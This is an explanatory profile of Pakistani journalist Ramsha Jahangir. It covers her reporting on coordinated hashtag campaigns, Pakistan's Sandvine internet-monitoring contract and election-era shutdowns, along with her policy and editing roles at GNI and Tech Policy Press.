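# Ramsha Jahangir: From Reporting on Digital Rights in Pakistan to Editing Tech Policy Press

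## Who is Ramsha Jahangir?

Ramsha Jahangir is a Pakistani journalist and editor who covers technology and human rights. She is Deputy Editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication about technology and democracy, and divides her time between Amsterdam and Karachi. She previously reported for Dawn, Pakistan's leading English-language newspaper, and then worked on policy at the Global Network Initiative (GNI), where technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors work together to protect free expression and privacy.

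Jahangir writes about digital rights, which are human rights as they apply online, chiefly free expression, privacy and access to information. In Pakistan the term often has a practical meaning. For example, the lawyer Nighat Dad founded the Digital Rights Foundation there in 2012, and it runs workshops across the country on using the internet free from harassment and surveillance, according to IDRC, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries. Jahangir also often writes about platform governance, the rules that companies and governments set for what happens on social media and similar services. Examples include Facebook deleting a post under its own rules and a law ordering Facebook to delete it.

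Most of the biographical facts below come from the pages of organisations that employed Jahangir. These pages are good evidence for her job titles and the dates of announcements, but weaker evidence for the importance of her work. Nearly all of them describe her as "award-winning", though none names an award.

### Dawn and a master's degree

Neither Dawn nor any later employer says when Jahangir joined or left the newspaper. Her author page, Dawn's *Ramsha Jahangir*, lists seven articles. The first six date from 2 September 2020 to 21 April 2022, and the seventh appeared on 22 August 2024, well after she had moved to GNI. The list probably omits her early work, since she won data journalism awards in 2019. First Draft, an organisation that trained reporters to deal with misinformation, describes her in an undated profile, *Ramsha Jahangir*, as working at Dawn and "specialising in technology,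 data and human rights". She also published investigative work in the online magazine Coda Story.

A reporter covering digital rights in Pakistan constantly has to deal with the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), which licenses telephone and internet companies and orders online content blocked, and with the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 (PECA). PECA covers computer crimes such as hacking and fraud, but it is also the main legal basis for blocking content and for prosecuting people over what they write online. Section 37 lets the PTA act against material on broad grounds that include the glory of Islam, the security of Pakistan, public order and morality. The PTA makes the first judgment about what falls under them.

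The dispute over PECA continues. The Friday Times' *When Posts Become Crimes* (2026) discusses when a post stops being an opinion and becomes something the law should restrict. Digital Rights Monitor's *Senate unanimously passes Journalist Protection Bill* mentions that the International Federation of Journalists has urged Pakistan's Supreme Court to review the act. Surveillance is a related worry for the press. In July 2026, Journalism Pakistan's *DRF USA report warns of expanding cyber surveillance in Pakistan* reported a warning that spyware, interception systems and web monitoring threaten the privacy journalists depend on. The site also reported at the time that a court had refused bail in a PECA case.

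At some point in these years Jahangir took a joint Erasmus Mundus master's degree in journalism, media and globalisation from the University of Amsterdam and Aarhus University in Denmark. (Erasmus Mundus is a European Union scheme under which universities in different countries teach a degree together.) The Org's *Ramsha Jahangir*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, adds that she held a full scholarship. None of the biographies gives the years of study, but The Org's entry describes her duties at GNI and says she had "recently completed" the degree, so she probably graduated in or around 2022.

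### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) announced her appointment as Senior Policy and Communications Associate on 24 September 2022. In *GNI Welcomes New Additions to Staff* (2022), its executive director, Jason Pielemeier, said GNI had hired a reporter because her experience of covering difficult technology stories would help it expand its policy work and explain itself better in public. The announcement does not give her start date.

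The organisation began in October 2008, after its founders had negotiated for two years. Its central document, the GNI Principles, sets out how technology companies should respect users' free expression and privacy, including when a government demands that they censor something or hand over personal data. Global Network Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2024) puts the membership at more than 100, and Global Network Initiative's *Who We Are* lists academics, civil society organisations, companies and investors as four groups with equal voice. Academics contribute research, civil society groups contribute human rights knowledge and local contacts, and investors consider the Principles when deciding where to invest. Only the companies commit to applying the Principles in their own businesses.

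By 2017 Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo were members of the Global Network Initiative, and seven telecommunications firms, including Nokia, Orange, Telenor and Vodafone, joined that year. Those seven had more than 1.5 billion customers in over 120 countries, by the initiative's count. OONI, a civil society group that measures internet censorship, joined in August 2025, according to the initiative's *Membership* page.

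More than a third of the Global Network Initiative's (GNI) members come from what its *Members* page calls the "majority world". Jahangir and many of her colleagues use a similar term, the Global Majority, for the peoples and countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most of the world's population lives. People who prefer it to "developing world" generally want a name that does not measure these countries against richer ones. Usama Khilji, who directs the Pakistani research and advocacy group Bolo Bhi, became GNI's Vice Chair in October 2024, as GNI announced in *GNI welcomes Usama Khilji as Vice Chair* (2024).

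Independent assessors examine each company in the Global Network Initiative every two to three years, and the round covering 2021 and 2022 included eleven companies. The assessors look for good-faith efforts to apply the Principles, "with improvement over time", a looser test than compliance with a law. The companies pay annual fees that rise with their revenue, according to the initiative's *Join GNI*. They hold half the seats on the board, and members from outside the industry hold the other half, under an independent chair. So when Jahangir left daily journalism, she went from reporting on technology companies to working for an organisation that some of them help to fund and govern.

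At GNI, she organised the Policy Committee's work and output and had a leading role in internal and public communications. GNI's policy work consists largely of statements, comments on draft regulations and meetings with officials. The topics listed in Global Network Initiative's *Empower Policy* include internet shutdowns, rules on online content, government surveillance, the governance of data and networks, and artificial intelligence.

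As part of this work, Jahangir supported advocacy on risk assessment and human rights due diligence, according to her speaker biography at CPDP, an annual conference on privacy and data protection in Brussels. In a risk assessment, a company works out in advance what harm its service could do. Human rights due diligence is broader: the company looks for effects on people's rights, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and reports publicly on it. A mobile operator entering a new country, for instance, might study how often the government there orders shutdowns and decide beforehand how staff should respond to one. Companies used to do this voluntarily, if at all, but European law has begun to require it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms on illegal content, risk and transparency, obliges the largest platforms to assess the risks their services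 create. Jahangir later wrote about that law as a journalist. The biographies do not connect her with particular GNI statements, so it is hard to tell how far she shaped the organisation's positions.

Tech Policy Press describes her as having "led Policy and Communications" at GNI. Her title, Senior Policy and Communications Associate, was slightly less grand, but Global Network Initiative's *Team* page also lists leading policy advocacy and overseeing external communications as her responsibilities. Her exact leaving date is uncertain, but she was still in the post when Tech Policy Press wrote her biography for its 2024 fellowship and had left by 17 January 2025. In May 2025, GNI appointed Shreya Tewari, formerly of the British regulator Ofcom, to lead policy and communications (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Welcomes Shreya Tewari as Policy and Communications Lead*, 2025).

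After leaving the Global Network Initiative (GNI), Jahangir advised it and occasionally represented it as a Senior Fellow. GNI described this role as independent of her full-time job as an editor. It is unclear whether she still holds the role, because an undated copy of GNI's *Team* page does not list her.

In November 2025, GNI admitted AppLogic Networks as an observer. The company was formerly Sandvine, whose role in Pakistan's internet monitoring Jahangir had helped investigate. According to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes New Observer Member* (2025), the firm had new owners and had promised to concentrate on democracies. It has since become a full member. Jahangir had left GNI's staff months before the firm joined, and nothing in GNI's announcement links her to the decision.

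### Tech Policy Press

Jahangir began writing for Tech Policy Press while she was still at GNI. She was one of seven part-time fellows for 2024 in a programme the publication had launched in August 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2024* names Reset, an initiative that works on technology and democracy, as the programme's funder. As a reporting fellow, she wrote articles mostly on Pakistan and the regulation of online platforms. By February 2024 she had appeared on the publication's podcast as a fellow to discuss Pakistan's election. The notes to Tech Policy Press' *Pakistan and the Intersection of Tech & Elections* (2024) describe her as a Pakistani journalist then living in the Netherlands.

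Jahangir's fellowship led to a full-time job as Associate Editor, which *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows* (Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer, 2025) announced on 17 January 2025. Two other fellows from her year, Dean Jackson and Amber Sinha, became part-time contributing editors at the same time.

She has since held two more titles. She was Senior Editor by 20 December 2025, according to a mirror of her Bluesky profile (Jahangir, *Ramsha Jahangir*). She still had that title on 1 March 2026, when *Tech Policy Press Welcomes New Assistant Editor, Tech Reporting Fellow* (Hendrix, 2026) quoted her on a new fellowship for reporting on technology in the United Kingdom, shared with the British outlet openDemocracy. She became Deputy Editor between then and 26 August 2026, when *Solana Larsen Named Managing Editor of Tech Policy Press* (Hendrix, 2026) listed her under that title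 among the people who would work with the new managing editor. One copy of her Tech Policy Press author page, *Ramsha Jahangir*, still lists her as Senior Editor.

Tech Policy Press has a small staff. On the masthead, Jahangir is listed below Justin Hendrix, chief executive and editor, and Solana Larsen, managing editor, and above an assistant editor and three contributing editors. Outside contributors, who include lawyers, researchers, advocates and technologists as well as journalists, do most of the writing. There are more than 2,000 of them, according to CPDP's *Ramsha Jahangir*. The publication also produces a podcast, holds events and works with other newsrooms on investigations.

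Tech Policy Press also says it wants "to advance a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", and its listed concerns include concentrated power, surveillance, election integrity and racism. This aim influences its choice of subjects and sets it apart from a general newspaper such as Dawn, but does not make its reporting unreliable.

Tech Policy Press gets most of its money from foundations. Hendrix and his co-founder Bryan Jones paid most of the early costs themselves, with small donations from individuals. The Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation gave grants in 2022, and Reset.tech gave one in 2023. In both 2024 and 2025, the funders included Reset.tech and the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations, and DuckDuckGo made a charitable donation each year. DuckDuckGo runs a search engine that competes with Google, so it has a commercial interest in some of the policies the publication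 covers. Tech Policy Press lists its donors by year, but not the sums they gave, and says it makes editorial decisions independently of them. It also acknowledges that it sometimes publishes people whose organisations share its funders.

Under Tech Policy Press's rules, opinions belong to the authors who express them and do not necessarily reflect the views of the publication, its board or the people on its masthead. So Jahangir does not endorse an article's argument by editing or commissioning it. Guests in her interviews likewise speak for themselves. Evidence of her own views has to come from what she has written or said in her own name.

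## What did the reporting for Dawn show about politics on social media?

Much of Jahangir's reporting for Dawn covered organised groups that made political messages on social media look more popular than they were. In April 2019, for example, Jahangir (2019) reported in *Journalists targeted with coordinated smear campaigns online* that the top three Twitter trends in Pakistan were malicious campaigns against the journalists Marvi Sirmed, Mubashir Zaidi and Umar Cheema.

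In December 2019, she and Shaheryar Popalzai, a digital strategy consultant with the newspaper's parent company, published an investigation on Dawn's website explaining how such campaigns work. A version ran in the print edition on 2 December.

Twitter, now called X, showed users a list of the topics trending in their country. Many were hashtags, words or phrases after a # sign that link posts on the same subject. Jahangir and Popalzai found that a few hundred people could put a hashtag on the list in half an hour, where it would look like something the public cared about.

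### How a small group makes a hashtag trend

To see the process for themselves, the reporters asked one of the organisers, Farhan Virk, to make an arbitrary hashtag trend. Virk led Team IK, a network of supporters of Imran Khan, who was then prime minister and head of the party Pakistan Tehreek-i-Insaf (PTI). Tomato prices had just soared, so Virk proposed #BoycottTomatoes for the night of 18 November 2019. It went like this:

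1. Virk asked his followers, of whom he had more than 260,000, whether they agreed with a boycott. He took 5,000 views in 15 minutes as the sign of enough interest.
2. He collected pictures of tomatoes in advance, so that there would be something to post.
3. At 11 p.m. he told everyone to grab their keyboards. His team coordinated through several WhatsApp groups, and he said about 350 of its 2,000 members were active that night.
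4. At least five accounts with large followings, four of them on his team, pushed the hashtag to a wider audience.
5. By 11.30 p.m. it was trending. Later that night other users began posting about it, mostly out of curiosity or to condemn it, and so gave it more traffic.

The hashtag had about 2,000 tweets and retweets when it reached the list, yet it ranked above #JusticeForSaleinPakistan, which had almost 16,000. Twitter's ranking favoured sudden spikes over steady growth, and new terms over familiar ones. So a group that posts all at once can outrank a much larger one that posts over a day. Dawn later counted 594 users, who wrote up to 1,120 tweets with the hashtag, and 6,277 retweets.

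This was a single trial, and the organiser chose the wording and the time. It is still good evidence that the method works, because the reporters watched it from start to finish. Dawn had also, in effect, commissioned a fake trend of the kind Twitter's rules prohibited, though it told its readers so.

The investigation's main case is #ArrestAntiPakJournalists, which became Pakistan's top trend on 4 July 2019. It circulated with a composite picture of well-known journalists, some of them frequent critics of the government and the military. Dawn found that 2,493 users first posted the hashtag and that others retweeted it more than 44,000 times, or about 18 retweets per original user. Users with large followings posted the hashtag to condemn it, so not all of these retweets represent support. Dawn concluded that the hashtag spread so widely because of the outrage.

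The organisers worked quite openly. Some posted invitations to their WhatsApp groups on Twitter, so the reporters could read the instructions. One group of more than 190 people, run by a nationalist network called Team Pakistan Zindabad, told each member to post at least 30 to 50 tweets and over 300 retweets of #BringBackTraitors. Members did not have to write much, and more than 700 of the tweets Dawn analysed contained only the hashtag. Supporters of Tehreek-i-Labbaik Pakistan, a religious party that campaigns against blasphemy, ran a similar operation against Khan's government. One of their accounts sent 1,059 tweets for a single hashtag.

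Most organisers were students who worked unpaid and saw themselves as patriots in an information war. A few worked for hire, including Huzaifa, who quoted 50,000 to 60,000 rupees for a trend.

These networks also needed accounts with many followers, since a tweet from a large account can reach more people. They gained followers partly through exchanges, in which dozens of accounts offered to follow anyone who followed them back. Some exchanges, such as "PTI Follow Team 50k", were for supporters of one party. Virk said that a user who followed 400 people a day would gain 400 followers in return. Followers gained this way make an account look influential, but they may have little interest in what it posts.

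Twitter told Dawn that it banned "attempts to game trends", whatever the political views behind them. The organisers' statements suggest that it enforced the rule to some extent. Virk said his team had cut its operations by half, and that it lost 15 to 20 big accounts in each campaign against India or in support of Kashmir. But another group leader had lost at least 15 accounts and kept opening new ones.

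### Were 95% of political trends artificial?

Jahangir and Popalzai also reported that almost 95% of the trending political campaigns in Pakistan were artificially boosted. They did not explain how they arrived at this number. Their note on methods covers only five hashtags, which they selected to study networks of different political alignments between December 2018 and November 2019. They downloaded the tweets for each hashtag and looked for repeated text, bursts of activity and unusually busy accounts.

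Five hand-picked cases can show how manipulation works but not how common it is. To estimate a percentage, the reporters would have needed a list of all the political trends in some period and a fixed rule for deciding which were artificial. They described an artificial campaign as one in which supporters distort traffic from "a very small base of human users", but did not say how small. It is unclear how they would classify a hashtag that a party launched but many thousands of people then willingly used. Tweet counts also don't show whether the people posting believed what they wrote. In a tweet promoting the investigation, Jahangir made an even broader claim by applying the 95% to trending hashtags in general.

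A larger study, *Towards Understanding Trends Manipulation in Pakistan Twitter* (Kausar, Tahir and Mehmood, 2021), suggests that the degree of manipulation varies a lot. It covered 665 trending hashtags from three separate weeks between November 2020 and January 2021, and used a program trained to recognise "manipulators", users who post many similar tweets in quick succession, especially before a hashtag starts to trend. About 4.4% of accounts fitted this description, and they wrote 25.6% of the tweets. In eight hashtags from disputes between rival parties, manipulators wrote between 8% and 55% of the tweets, so the proportion of trends counted as "artificial" would depend heavily on the cutoff. The study left out retweets, which made up most of the traffic in Dawn's examples, and it neither confirms nor refutes the 95% figure.

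Dawn's claim that people, "not bots", run these campaigns is also too simple. A year earlier, Digital Rights Monitor's *Investigative study finds custom made 'bot platforms' contributing to trending political hashtags* (2018) had reported that automated accounts contributed significantly. Kausar and colleagues classed 51.5% of the manipulators as human, but their program for telling people from bots was wrong about one time in seven, so this narrow majority is uncertain.

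The disagreement is partly about terminology. Digital Rights Monitor's *Twitter Accounts Behind the Hashtag #ArrestAntiPakJournalists* (2019) attributed that campaign to roughly 600 to 800 "human-bots", its term for accounts, often fake, that people operate by hand. It classified accounts this way partly because they had few followers and had posted six or more tweets, which could also be true of many genuine enthusiasts.

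Evidence from India supports Dawn's description of the method. For *Trend Alert* (2021), researchers joined 600 WhatsApp groups that backed the Bharatiya Janata Party in the 2019 general election, and found 75 campaigns in which organisers gave volunteers lists of ready-made tweets. According to *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023), 62 of the campaigns' 75 hashtags (83%) trended nationally on the day. This figure does not measure the share of all trends that came from such campaigns.

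### Prizes and the First Draft interview

Jahangir had already won two prizes for her work on these subjects. At the Pakistan Data Journalism Awards on 28 February 2019, which drew 76 entries, she won Best Use of Data in a News Report or Series and Best Data Journalist Portfolio (Print), as Dawn (2019) reported. The organiser, the nonprofit Media Matters for Democracy, praised her "in-depth and tenacious coverage of online freedom of expression issues" and her work on social media regulation and political parties' manipulation of online conversations. Sahar Habib Ghazi, a juror, commended her skill at turning data into a story.

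In an interview with First Draft at the end of 2019, Jahangir called coordinated activity the year's biggest development in disinformation. She said it had led to more smear campaigns against journalists, news organisations and critics of the government. She also thought the online space for journalists was shrinking because propagandists had taught people to dismiss critical reporting as bias or "fake news". She mentioned the hashtag #JournalismNotAgenda, which the ruling party's official account had amplified.

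Dawn was itself a target of these campaigns, so Jahangir was not a detached observer. She also didn't measure how much the space was shrinking. But her reporting includes cases of real harm. In November 2019, for example, Umar Cheema lost access to his Twitter account after a group of small accounts reported it together.

She wanted Twitter to publish more about how it moderates content. She said that it faced accusations of helping India silence Kashmiris by suspending their accounts, and that coordinated groups were abusing its reporting feature to get opponents suspended. She also wanted the public to question what they found online before sharing it.

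### Mass reporting on Facebook

Jahangir's *Facebook removes network of accounts, pages ‘operated from Pakistan’*, published in Dawn in September 2020, described the abuse of reporting features. Facebook had removed 453 accounts, 103 pages, 78 groups and 107 Instagram accounts. Many of them belonged to a network that urged users to report critics of Islam and of Pakistan's government so that Facebook would take down the critics' accounts. Some of the targets belonged to the Ahmadi community, a religious minority.

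The details came from *Reporting for Duty*, the Stanford Internet Observatory's study of the part of the network that Facebook had shared with its researchers. Leaders chose the targets in private groups, then sent more popular pages lists of up to 80 profiles with direct links for reporting them. The network also had a browser extension that automated the reports and tutorials on creating fake accounts. Shelby Grossman, a Stanford researcher, told Jahangir that this was the first example of coordinated mass reporting in a network that Facebook had suspended.

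Jahangir does not say in the story how many people lost their accounts because of the network. Some of the targets had broken Facebook's rules, for instance by using insulting fake names. Facebook attributed the network to individuals in Pakistan, and Jahangir does not quote Facebook or Stanford as blaming the state.

### The social media rules of 2020 and 2021

Meanwhile, the government was trying to get more control over what platforms removed. In February 2020 it released rules under PECA that required social media companies to open an office in Islamabad, store data in Pakistan and remove whatever the authorities specified within 24 hours, or six in an emergency. Facebook was already removing most of the links the PTA reported, 12,226 of 14,296 (86%), according to figures the regulator gave for Dawn's *Digital firms ask govt to rethink rules for online regulation* (2020).

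The government issued a revised version that November but kept the deadlines. Companies that disobeyed risked a ban or a fine of up to 500 million rupees (then about $3.14 million), according to Global Voices' *In Pakistan social media platforms risk bans under new draconian rules* (2020).

Jahangir covered the industry's response from Aarhus, which suggests she had begun her master's degree by then. In Dawn's *Tech firms seek PM’s support for critical changes to new rules* (2020), she reported on a letter to Imran Khan from the Asia Internet Coalition, whose members include Facebook, Google and Twitter. The companies objected to storing data locally and argued that the rules went further than PECA allowed. They also complained that the PTA had broken its promise to show them a draft.

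The Pakistan Federal Union of Journalists challenged the rules in court, and by the following February the attorney general had assured the court that he would consult everyone concerned. Dawn's *Tech firms urge AGP to release consultation plan on social media rules* (2021), also by Jahangir, reported that the companies were still waiting for a timetable.

Both of her stories consist largely of the coalition's letters, and neither includes a reply from the government. The companies had a commercial interest in avoiding the cost of local offices and data storage, but the journalists' union also criticized the rules. So did the Global Network Initiative, Jahangir's future employer, which urged the government to withdraw them because of their vague wording and serious penalties. The union's criticism is better evidence of opposition outside the industry, because the Initiative's members included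 Facebook and Google.

The objections had limited effect. In June 2021 the coalition said that a third draft had "regressed", according to Dawn's *Govt’s revised internet rules fuel tension with tech firms* (2021). The International Bar Association's *Pakistan tightens restrictions on social media giants* describes the new rules the government brought in that October, which set a 48-hour deadline for removing content.

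### After Imran Khan's removal

Parliament removed Khan as prime minister in April 2022, and his supporters used their online methods against the new government. In Dawn's *The curious case of anti-state smear campaigns on Twitter*, published on 14 April, Jahangir reported that an Urdu hashtag meaning "imported government unacceptable" had generated 17 million tweets, including retweets. That was equivalent to five tweets for each of Pakistan's 3.4 million Twitter accounts. Some of the traffic came from abroad, and one account posted the hashtag more than 1,000 times.

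Hashtags attacking the army spread at the same time, and one reached 410,000 tweets. Federal investigators began arresting PTI activists, and the party denied running the attacks. Asad Baig of Media Matters for Democracy, who had been on the jury for Jahangir's awards, told her that 30% of the accounts using one anti-army hashtag, and 45% of those using another, had also posted the pro-Khan one. He also said that the most active accounts had a history of supporting the PTI, but that it would be wrong to blame the party for all such campaigns. The overlap does not prove that the party gave instructions, because the pro-Khan hashtag was so popular that many politically active users would have posted it anyway.

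On 20 April Khan answered questions in a live audio event on Twitter. Jahangir reported in Dawn's *Former PM Imran hosts record-breaking ‘Twitter rally’* (2022) that more than 446,000 users took part, with an average of 165,000 listening at a time. The 165,000 was probably the peak, not the average. ProPakistani reported it as the highest number of live listeners, and one of the hosts put the record at just over 164,000 in a tweet that The Express Tribune reproduced. The previous record was about 57,000.

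Jahangir returned to the subject that June in a feature for Eos, a magazine published by Dawn. The pro-Khan hashtag had passed 106 million tweets by the end of April. She noted that activists who had once labelled journalists "anti-state" now faced raids and arrests under the same label. She also asked whether Khan's online following would turn into support offline, and the early signs were mixed. Khan had predicted that two to three million people would join his march on Islamabad in May, but estimates put the turnout at close to 20,000. In surveys she cited, only around 10% of Pakistanis used social media as their main source of news, while 45 to 50% relied mostly on television and other traditional media.

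## How did Jahangir help uncover Pakistan's internet monitoring contract?

In October 2019, Jahangir and Umer Ali, a Pakistani journalist living abroad, revealed the terms of an $18.5 million contract for the Web Monitoring System, Pakistan's national system for inspecting and blocking internet traffic. The press often calls it the firewall. The investigation appeared in the New York-based Coda Story.

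### From the Senate to the contract

The system had come up in Pakistan's Senate that May. Senators from several parties asked about an agreement with Sandvine, a company founded in Canada that makes equipment for analysing network traffic. They were mostly worried that American or Israeli intelligence agencies would get Pakistan's data, and much less worried about what their own government might do with it.

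According to The News' *US firm to monitor internet traffic in Pakistan* (2019), the government replied in writing that the PTA had signed no contract and was spending no public money. Telecom operators had signed one after the PTA told them to install a monitoring system, and they were sharing the cost. The PTA had also obtained security undertakings from Sandvine and from the vendor, the Pakistani firm Inbox Business Technologies. The minister for parliamentary affairs, Azam Swati, reluctantly agreed to send the matter to a committee.

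The official reason for the system was "grey traffic", mainly international calls that bypass licensed carriers, costing them and the government money. But the 2010 regulations behind it require the monitoring and blocking of any traffic that starts or ends in Pakistan, encrypted or not.

Jahangir reported on the plan in Dawn's *Concerns over new govt plans to monitor online traffic* on 8 June 2019. Wahajus Siraj, a member of the prime minister's task force on IT and telecoms, told her that the regulations could justify blocking WhatsApp and virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocks. Dawn also had an email in which a PTA official gave Siraj two reasons for the system: the Supreme Court wanted action on grey traffic, and the prime minister had asked for something "to address immorality and indecency in the country".

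The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) objected the same day. In its *PTA Clarification* (2019), a spokesperson accused Dawn of using selective information to suggest that the system was about national security, and said it was about grey traffic. But the spokesperson also said that an automated system for identifying blasphemous, immoral or "anti-state" content would be lawful, which made it harder to believe that the PTA was only concerned with phone calls.

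Parts of the Dawn story are less accurate. Usama Khilji of Bolo Bhi told Jahangir that nobody had advertised a tender, but the PTA had published one in March 2018. The story also reported a fear that Sandvine would have easy access to all digital information, "including WhatsApp". WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so network equipment can detect that someone is using the app but can't read what they write.

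Ali had meanwhile noticed Sandvine's name in press coverage of the Senate. He pitched the story, found that Jahangir was already working on it, and suggested they collaborate. In *‘Some risks are not worth taking’*, Kamran (2019) interviewed both of them for Digital Rights Monitor about how they reported the story. Jahangir said the reporting took three to four months. The PTA gave them one-line comments, and its chairman was not available for an interview. They had to rely on third parties until long-distance carriers and telecom operators shared the contract with them.

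The PTA was making the operators pay for the system, and Luqman Kamil, who advised operators, complained that the contract gave Sandvine control over something they had funded. These grievances may be why the operators shared the contract, but they are no reason to doubt that it was real.

### What was in the contract?

Coda Story reported that the contract was dated 12 December 2018. The parties included Inbox, as Sandvine's local partner, and the Pakistan Telecommunication Company Limited (PTCL), the country's main distributor of internet bandwidth. The system would use deep packet inspection to monitor communications and record traffic and call data on the PTA's behalf.

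Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying an address and contents. Ordinary network equipment needs only the address to forward a packet. With deep packet inspection, the equipment also examines the contents, which Coda Story compared to opening letters in a postal depot. Network operators have innocent uses for this, such as finding out which services are causing congestion, but a government can use it to recognise and block forbidden websites or apps. If a website uses HTTPS, the web's standard encryption, whoever runs the equipment can usually tell which site a person is visiting but not what they read or write there.

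The PTA told the reporters that it had never had a contract with Inbox or Sandvine, but that the companies may have been supplying the telecom industry. This denial was misleading, though it could be literally true if only the operators and vendors signed. Coda Story did not name the PTA as a signatory. In its March 2018 tender, the PTA had invited bids for a national system to identify and block content unlawful under PECA. It had then told the operators to install such a system, which would work on its behalf.

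Other reporting soon supported the story. In The Express Tribune, *Privacy under threat* (Ahmed, 2019) gave the same price and cited sources who said the PTA had signed through Inbox. PTA officials told the newspaper that Sandvine had won the contract under the public procurement rules. One said that Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the country's most powerful spy agency, had helped check the equipment for back doors. In March 2020, the PTA's chairman told a Senate committee that a contract with Sandvine had been signed following "proper procedure". Ghani (2020) found this in the committee's report and cited it in *PTA enters contract with Sandvine, no security audit conducted*. The contract's existence was no longer in dispute, though it is still not clear whether the PTA itself signed it.

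The investigation was also embarrassing for Sandvine, which had said in 2012 that it would not bid to build an internet filter for Pakistan's government. Local rights groups had thanked it for that decision. A former team leader on one of its projects told the reporters that Sandvine was already supplying PTCL by 2014, and a PTCL tender notice showed its services in use by 2016. These earlier sales don't prove that Sandvine broke its word, because selling equipment to a telecom company is not the same as building a national filter. The 2018 contract was much closer to what it had promised not to do. Sandvine did not respond to the reporters' questions.

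Sandvine already had a bad reputation. In 2018 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab reported that someone was using the company's equipment in Turkey, Egypt and Syria to redirect people downloading ordinary software to copies bundled with spyware. Coda Story had no evidence that this happened in Pakistan.

### Risks and omissions

Ali told Kamran he worried more about Jahangir than about himself, because he lived abroad and she had already had trouble with the PTA over her reporting. He used the encrypted messaging app Signal with his sources. Jahangir said she routinely took digital security measures, and that the editor asked her to be careful around publication.

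The story ran in Coda Story partly because Ali already freelanced there and doubted that any outlet in Pakistan would publish it uncensored. Jahangir's explanation was that Coda was interested. Pakistani newspapers did cover the story once it was out, which was less risky than publishing the findings first. Dawn's *Govt working with controversial firm to monitor internet traffic* (2019) summarised it on 25 October, including the price and the PTA's denial.

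Even abroad, the reporters left some things out. Ali withheld a source's account of an incident involving an older surveillance system, and Jahangir said they were "careful to not add a few sensitive bits". She also said their sources were censoring themselves, which limited the investigation.

After publication, the PTA replied to Ali with what he called "a very angry tweet". Both reporters declined to say whether the authorities had contacted them. When Kamran asked what advice they had for journalists who hold back from sensitive subjects, Jahangir replied: "In times like these, some risks are not worth taking."

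It is unclear when the system started working. An Inbox employee told the reporters in 2019 that it was not yet operational. In a follow-up in early 2020, Coda Story reported that the PTA described it as fully operational across Pakistan. But in March the PTA's chairman told senators that a security audit would have to wait until the system was installed. Perhaps the PTA had installed only part of it, or one of the statements was wrong.

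### The 2024 election

Jahangir returned to the subject in 2024, while she was working for GNI and had a fellowship at Tech Policy Press. Pakistan voted on 8 February, with Imran Khan in prison and his party, the PTI, unable to run under its own name. In *Internet* (2024), an opinion piece for Al Jazeera, she wrote that social media was unreachable at least three times in January and that many users lost access to X for more than 72 hours after the vote. Some voters could not confirm where their polling station was because they had no mobile connection.

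She argued that such disruptions violate basic rights, damage the economy and rarely work, since people find other ways to get online. On 18 February, for example, demand for VPNs more than doubled. She put the cost of a day without internet at 1.3 billion rupees, or $15.6 million. The dollar figure is too high, apparently because someone used the exchange rate for Indian rupees. At Pakistan's rate, 1.3 billion rupees was less than $5 million.

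At the time, there was only circumstantial evidence that the disruption of X was deliberate. The disruption coincided with protests over alleged vote rigging, but the PTA called it a "technical glitch". The government later confirmed that it had banned the site.

In an interview that month with Tech Policy Press, Jahangir also described how the PTI used technology to get around censorship. The party used an AI-generated version of Khan's voice to deliver speeches that it said he had written in prison or dictated through his lawyers. A chatbot on his Facebook page told people where to vote. Jahangir thought the party had been "very responsible" because it clearly labelled the audio as synthetic. She added that deepfakes of Khan had also circulated, and that many Pakistanis have little experience judging such material.

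### Phone interception and the ban on X

By July, Jahangir was writing about a second surveillance system, which the 2019 investigation had not covered. The Lawful Intercept Management System lets intelligence agencies listen to calls, read text messages and see which websites people visit. In *Pakistan On Verge of Techno-Authoritarian Turn*, Jahangir (2024) discussed a High Court judgment in a case about leaked recordings of private phone calls, some of them Khan's. The court estimated that the system could monitor more than 4 million people at once, though the number actually monitored may be different. The court also found that the authorities had never sought a warrant under the 2013 law that is supposed to govern surveillance.

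According to the same article, the Interior Ministry defended the ban on X in another court, saying that the site threatened "peace and national security" by spreading misinformation and inciting violence, and that it had not complied with local rules. The ministry argued that the ban was lawful under PECA and compatible with the constitutional right to free expression. It noted that the government had lifted a similar ban on TikTok after the company agreed to obey Pakistani law. Some in government argued that Pakistan was only following a global trend towards tighter control.

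Jahangir rejected the comparison with other countries because, she argued, Pakistan's controls lack three things:

- **Transparency.** The government had spent months denying or obscuring the ban on X before it admitted it.
- **Clear law.** The authorities expected companies to prohibit content that violated "religious, cultural, or ethnic sensitivities", which is very hard to define. A court had also found that the rules the ministry cited appeared to violate the constitution.
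- **Independent oversight.** The ISI could intercept communications without a judge's approval.

She wanted a law with specific criteria for removing content, restrictions no broader than necessary, and judges who could review each decision.

The argument about oversight is the strongest because it rests on a court's findings. Her claim that democracies moderate content without sacrificing rights is weaker because she gives no example. She also doesn't examine whether posts on X had incited violence. But her argument doesn't depend on the answer, since a government with a genuine security problem can still publish its orders and ask a judge for a warrant.

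The High Court's criticism had little immediate effect. By late August, the Supreme Court had restored the interception regime, according to *Digital check-post* (2024), a Dawn column by a co-founder of Bolo Bhi.

### Is the firewall new?

That summer Pakistan's internet slowed down for weeks, and WhatsApp users had trouble sending pictures and voice notes. The IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, blamed heavy use of VPNs, but acknowledged on 15 August that the government was upgrading its "web management system". The PTA's chairman blamed a faulty undersea cable. According to Samaa TV's *Govt confirms installation of advanced web management system*, he also said the government was upgrading the existing system, not installing a new firewall.

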